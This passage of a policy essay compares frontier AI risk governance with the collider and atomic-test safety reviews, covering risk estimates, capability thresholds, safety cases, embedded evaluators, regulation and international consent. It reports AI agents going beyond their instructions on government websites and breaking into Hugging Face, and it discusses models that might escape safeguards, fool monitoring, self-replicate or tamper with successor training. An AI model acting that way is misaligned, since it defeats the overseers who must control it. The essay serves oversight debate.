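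| Tegmark, 2025 | Humans lose control of a superintelligence | About 90% | 300,000 |
| Amodei, 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% | 33,000 to 83,000 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | 67,000 |
| Median of 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 17,000 |
| Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | 1.6% | 5,300 |

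All of these are estimates, unlike most of the figures for RHIC. They can't be used directly to calculate expected deaths, because disempowerment or the ruin of a civilisation might leave many people alive. But they are so far above Compton's three in a million that the wording hardly matters for the comparison. Even if only a hundredth of the researchers' 5% referred to extinction, that would still be about 170 times Compton's figure. The exception is LeCun's estimate of below one in 10,000, which could mean three in a million or less.

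Bates's and Tegmark's calculations differ by a factor of more than 50 because they started from different guesses. Bates thought that averages mislead when the uncertainty is so wide, and preferred to say that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. That describes the uncertainty fairly but is a poor guide to action, because expected deaths depend on the average risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1% faces an average risk of about 15%.

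An estimate can also be repeated widely without any new evidence for it. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to those 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nearly all the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models tended to give higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. Many of the models mentioned polls or experts in their explanations, so they are probably repeating what people have published, and a reader who asks one may infer a consensus that doesn't exist.

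### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster can count past cases, as insurers do, or work from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment. Nobody can check whether a person is any good at judging events that happen once or never, and turning that judgment into a percentage makes speculation look like measurement.

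Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that experts' feeling that the risk is about 5% isn't one. They accept that evidence of an existential danger might come too late to be useful, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much on preparing for an alien invasion.

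*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that putting beliefs into numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can see who is usually right about AI. Numbers can also be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of planning. Checking forecasters this way works well for questions that get a definite answer, such as when a model will pass a certain test. It doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to check the forecasts. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of good judgment about the long-term one, though how much weight to give it is uncertain and has to be judged.

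Unreliable numbers are no argument for going ahead. If nobody can show that the risk is 5%, nobody can show that it's negligible either, and a government that does nothing is acting as though it were. The physicists who reviewed RHIC had a theory that excluded the disaster, but nobody has one for superintelligence. LeCun and Yampolskiy both know the subject well, yet their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of almost 10,000. That doesn't show that the risk is high, only that neither has a calculation the other would have to accept.

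Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a government shouldn't use 5% to work out how much a regulation is worth, as Posner did with his figure of one in ten million for RHIC. Small changes in the guess would reverse the answer. But the estimates do show that the people building these systems don't claim the kind of assurance CERN gave.

### Thresholds in place of a probability

The companies mostly avoid stating a probability in their safety policies. Instead, they describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards while it is still in development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards,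 and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice. The framework doesn't give a number for how much risk can remain once it is "sufficiently minimized".

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power.

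According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy tied each level of ability to safeguards that were supposed to keep the risk acceptable. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't meet them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the simple model, fear of a rival raises the risk a nation will accept, and here the same fear led a company to change its written rule.

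One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect a doubling in how fast its models improve, with two years' normal progress made in one. AI, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that speedup, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that it had not relied on observations of current ones.

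Outsiders had some evidence. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*). METR calculated that figures in an unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the threshold. But Anthropic had kept some of its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report, so readers can't check a decision that rests on forecasts.

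Zinner also reports that Anthropic plans to respond to crossing the threshold by recording its critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, carrying out ambitious security research, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. These precautions are useful, but none of them halts development, and Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the tougher measures it recommends for the whole industry.

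A capability threshold is like beam energy in the collider reviews. It gives reviewers a measurable quantity that shows when they are entering new territory. But CERN's reviewers knew the LHC's energy exactly and still needed ninety pages of argument about black holes to conclude that it was safe. Similarly, knowing that AI research has doubled in speed matters a great deal, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe very uncertain.

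### Safety cases

The missing argument would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk based on evidence. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. The page, dated 28 September 2026, says developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

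The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere was in effect a safety case, because it gave a reason why the fire could not spread even if most of the report's numbers were wrong. The safeguards that OpenAI described in November 2026 support a different argument, that a dangerous model would be unable to get out and that somebody would notice in time if it started to. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

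Nobody could have offered that second assurance at Trinity, because nobody could have intervened in the following 35 seconds. A failure of AI might develop slowly enough for people to intervene. But the safeguards may not be independent, since a model capable of getting past the barriers might also be capable of fooling the monitoring. Calogero had the same doubt about the independence of the strangelet arguments.

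The chance that the argument is wrong is also a much bigger concern than it was for the colliders. Suppose that one AI safety case in ten has a serious flaw and that a flawed one leads to catastrophe one time in a hundred. The risk is then at least one in a thousand, more than 300 times Compton's figure, however convincing the rest of the case seems. Both inputs are hypothetical, but a company claiming a much smaller risk would have to explain why they are too high.

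The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ranked OpenAI first among the companies for risk assessment. It credited OpenAI's wider range of tests and its work with outside testers.

### Proposals for a numerical limit

Some researchers want a limit on the risk itself. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two approaches. A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do without safeguards, while a risk threshold limits how probable a given harm may be. They found risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. They recommended that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. They also thought regulators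 should ultimately set such limits.

No company or regulator is known to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The numbers in current policies describe the size of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers what those rules call catastrophic and systemic risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the definition as a foreseeable incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The word "foreseeable" is the definition's only indication of likelihood. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, but wants them to be "capability-based". Its latest proposal is for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but it does not specify the exact threshold.

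A decent argument against setting a numerical limit now is that companies estimating their own risk could choose assumptions that brought it under any limit, much as Parson expected governments to calculate the risk from RHIC after they had made up their minds. Without an accepted method of calculation, an official would have trouble proving the companies wrong. The British rules on nuclear waste worked because engineers could calculate how radioactive material moves through rock and water, and others could check the calculations.

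The argument is weaker when a company's own leader has already volunteered a figure. Even a regulator who allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, a far looser limit than Calogero's or Kent's, would have to refuse a project whose chief executive put the chance at 10%. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus doesn't contain that figure. Mowshowitz complained that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

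## Who decides on frontier AI and which nations are consulted

Without an agreed limit on the risk, each AI company decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to keep developing. OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026. On 18 August it paused some development because it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Four days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models differed, but neither had to convince an outside authority.

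### Pausing and restarting

OpenAI says its second pause, which covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, ran from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The dates may refer to different steps. Outsiders have no official record to check, because OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop or restart. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

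Anthropic has made similar decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed on 30 November that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build better ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei could extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

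These delays put a company at a disadvantage when, as Amodei wrote, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They show that companies can hold back despite competition. But the people who decide when a company has waited long enough also answer to its investors, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. Karpf (2026) made this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning it, and asked why the industry should regulate itself.

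The American government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Its review of new models is voluntary, and as of August it had not published the details. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

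### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun working inside two of the companies. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR, the nonprofit that measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions.

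The first big assessment showed how much redactions matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and conducted about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster.

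OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people there for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two plan a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
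- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December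 2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against their users.

| Reviewers | Who chose them | Their own stake | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's panel, 1999 | The laboratory's director | Careers in the field, and grants from the department paying for the collider | None known |
| CERN's safety group, 2008 | CERN's management | Four of the five worked at CERN | None known |
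| CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | The Council's president asked for its opinion | Physicists who advised CERN | None known |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | No payment, but social ties to AI companies | Anthropic can redact |
| OpenAI's four assessors, 2026 | OpenAI | Varies | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |

METR had less to gain from a reassuring answer than the physicists did, but Gyges (2026) denies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is independent. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

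The last point is the most serious, because an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be tactful. METR was not tactful in November, when it told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. Goodfire is a harder case. It reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

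The collider physicists published their calculations, so outsiders could check them. Kent and Calogero never worked at Brookhaven, but they found weak points in its safety case by reading it, as Plaga did with CERN's. Nobody can do the same with METR's report, because parts of it are redacted. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the race that worries the evaluators. Los Alamos had a similar reason for secrecy in 1946, and outsiders could not read its report until 1979.

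### What governments can block

The European Union has the strongest powers among governments that do not host the leading AI companies. Under its AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a certain scale of training, and must assess and reduce any serious risks the model poses across the Union. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules mainly concern the content the services produce. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but does not license their models.

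These rules mostly apply to products. The European Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Chinese measures exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public. A government can therefore keep a model out of its own market while the developer keeps using it elsewhere. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers may arise before release. A model could start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Banning the finished product would not protect a country from either, just as boycotting American uranium would not have protected it if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere.

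Only the government of a developer's own country has easy access to its laboratories. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026 in Transformer, which covers AI policy, compares three American proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
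- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

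The SAFE AI Act would come closest to dealing with dangers inside a laboratory, because its evaluators would be there before release without needing an invitation. Amodei has asked for something similar, with a federal centre deciding when a pause is warranted. Any of these proposals would move decisions from companies to an elected government, but the regulator would still answer only to Americans, like the federal board that Posner wanted for dangerous physics. None of the proposals, as Transformer describes them, gives other countries a part in the decision.

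### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On 12 November the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

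The plaintiffs have some advantages over Walter Wagner, who lost his case against the LHC because his fear was speculative and CERN was not a party. The companies do business in California, so a judge there can give them orders. Californian law requires a private plaintiff to show lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice it objects to. Public Citizen can also support its case with the defendants' own statements about the risk, whereas Wagner had to persuade judges that the physicists were wrong.

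The unfair-competition suit against five American companies may still lose for the reason Judge Gillmor gave in Hawaii, that such disputes belong in politics. California judges can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to make complex policy. The court would also have to decide what is unfair about a risk that the companies disclose and say they are trying to reduce. An order against the companies would not bind anyone in China.

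### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have begun to talk about the danger of AI, but their public accounts do not closely match. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

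The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A shared wish to keep AI under control is worth having, but it doesn't limit how much risk either country may take. A channel for incidents is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't give the other country a say beforehand.

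### Countries without a frontier developer

Governments elsewhere have known about the risk for years. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, none of which had a company at the frontier. By signing, they put their concern on record, which no government is known to have done about RHIC, but they did not agree to the risk.

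Many of these countries also want the technology. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for rules that meet the needs of poorer countries. Their statement put as much weight on access and development as on safety. This fits the simple model of national interest, in which poor countries may accept a bigger risk than the world as a whole would, provided they share the gains.

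In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies in which every country can take part or seek a place. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, summarises the evidence, and governments discuss it in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body can stop a project. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

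Even a well-informed government may have little influence, as in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but companies decide whether to submit them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. That month, a parliamentary committee asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

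On 30 November the MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to the United States about Anthropic's pause or the proposals for American powers to halt development. The answer three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned regular engagement with Washington, a meeting of G7 foreign ministers and the Prime Minister's call for an international agreement on four "guardrails", but did not say that the government had raised either subject.

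Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic directly for METR's unredacted report. White refused on 4 December because the contents were too commercially sensitive. Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that his committee needed evidence "to judge the risks faced by our country and constituents" (Byrne 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

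Under the international rules on cross-border harm, a government that suspected a danger could ask the host state to explain it in writing. Those rules did not require Anthropic to answer Byrne, because he was writing to a company on behalf of a committee of Parliament. There is no public record of any state asking the United States or China for such an explanation about frontier AI. There is no public record either of a company or a host government formally notifying the states that might be affected, or asking another state to consent to the risk. The closest equivalent is the notice that developers must give the European Commission about large models, which is a condition of selling in Europe.

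### The argument for a joint decision

The people who ran the earlier projects could defend not consulting other countries because they believed there was no risk to accept. The leaders of AI companies can't use this defence when some of them have publicly estimated the danger. Other countries have a much clearer claim to a say over a risk that its creators consider real than over one that was probably zero.

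One remedy is a joint body modeled on CERN, through which governments would together own or supervise the most advanced AI work. Any of them could ask for more evidence before the work went further. This would narrow the gap between the risk that one nation would accept and the risk the world would accept, because more of the people exposed would have a vote. It would also make it harder for the most optimistic developer to decide for everyone. CERN is an imperfect model, since all its members wanted the collider. A joint body for AI would need both the United States and China, and its members would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk before the work began.

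The other remedy is a moratorium. In October 2025 a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The scientific condition is close to Compton's rule for the atomic bomb, but Compton did not seek public consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how the United States and China might lead such a ban by limiting the size of training runs and tracking the chips that developers need.

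### Why the precedents may be a poor guide

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In 1945, by contrast, whether the nitrogen in the air could burn did not depend on how careful the physicists were. A government that simply voted yes or no on AI would be ignoring most of what determines the risk. But if the danger depends on the developers' choices, other countries have a stronger reason to want a say in those choices.

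The large benefits of AI are a better objection. The colliders were built to gain knowledge, which could wait a few years. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is anywhere near right, a long delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths, including in countries that have no AI developer. A body in which any government could veto progress might also block something that most people want. This is a strong argument against an indefinite ban but a much weaker one against a shared decision, since people who expect the benefits can weigh them too, and some countries at the UN are already asking for more access.

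Rivalry may be the hardest obstacle. When CERN switched on the LHC, nobody else was about to start a similar machine, so its members would have lost little by waiting. American companies have rivals at home and in China, and Amodei warns that declining to build powerful AI may leave it to authoritarian governments. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants a slower pace instead. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September, but that agreement looked difficult.

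Trinity is a reason not to rely too much on this argument, because fear of a German bomb started the project and the work continued after Germany surrendered. Rivals have also agreed to limit a shared danger before. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China stayed out and went on testing, but the treaty still ended most of the fallout. It worked partly because each side could detect the other's explosions from far away. Large data centres are also visible, but outsiders cannot see what runs inside them, so an agreement on AI would need inspectors with access to the kind of material that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

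The last objection is that AI has no single moment like the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 or the LHC's first beam. Companies train, test and use models continuously, and a dangerous one might do harm before anyone considers releasing it. A single vote is therefore a bad way to decide, but governments could still make decisions at particular points in development. Anthropic delayed its next model before the main training began, and its 14-day wait comes before a new model helps to build the next. OpenAI restarted its paused training on a particular day. A regulator could require approval at each of these points, much as nuclear inspectors do when a power station is built, fuelled and started.

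The problem would then be speed, because the international rules on cross-border harm give affected states up to six months to answer a notice, which is longer than the lead most of the American companies have over one another. Permanent inspectors acting for many governments could decide faster, if those governments agreed beforehand on what the inspectors were allowed to approve.
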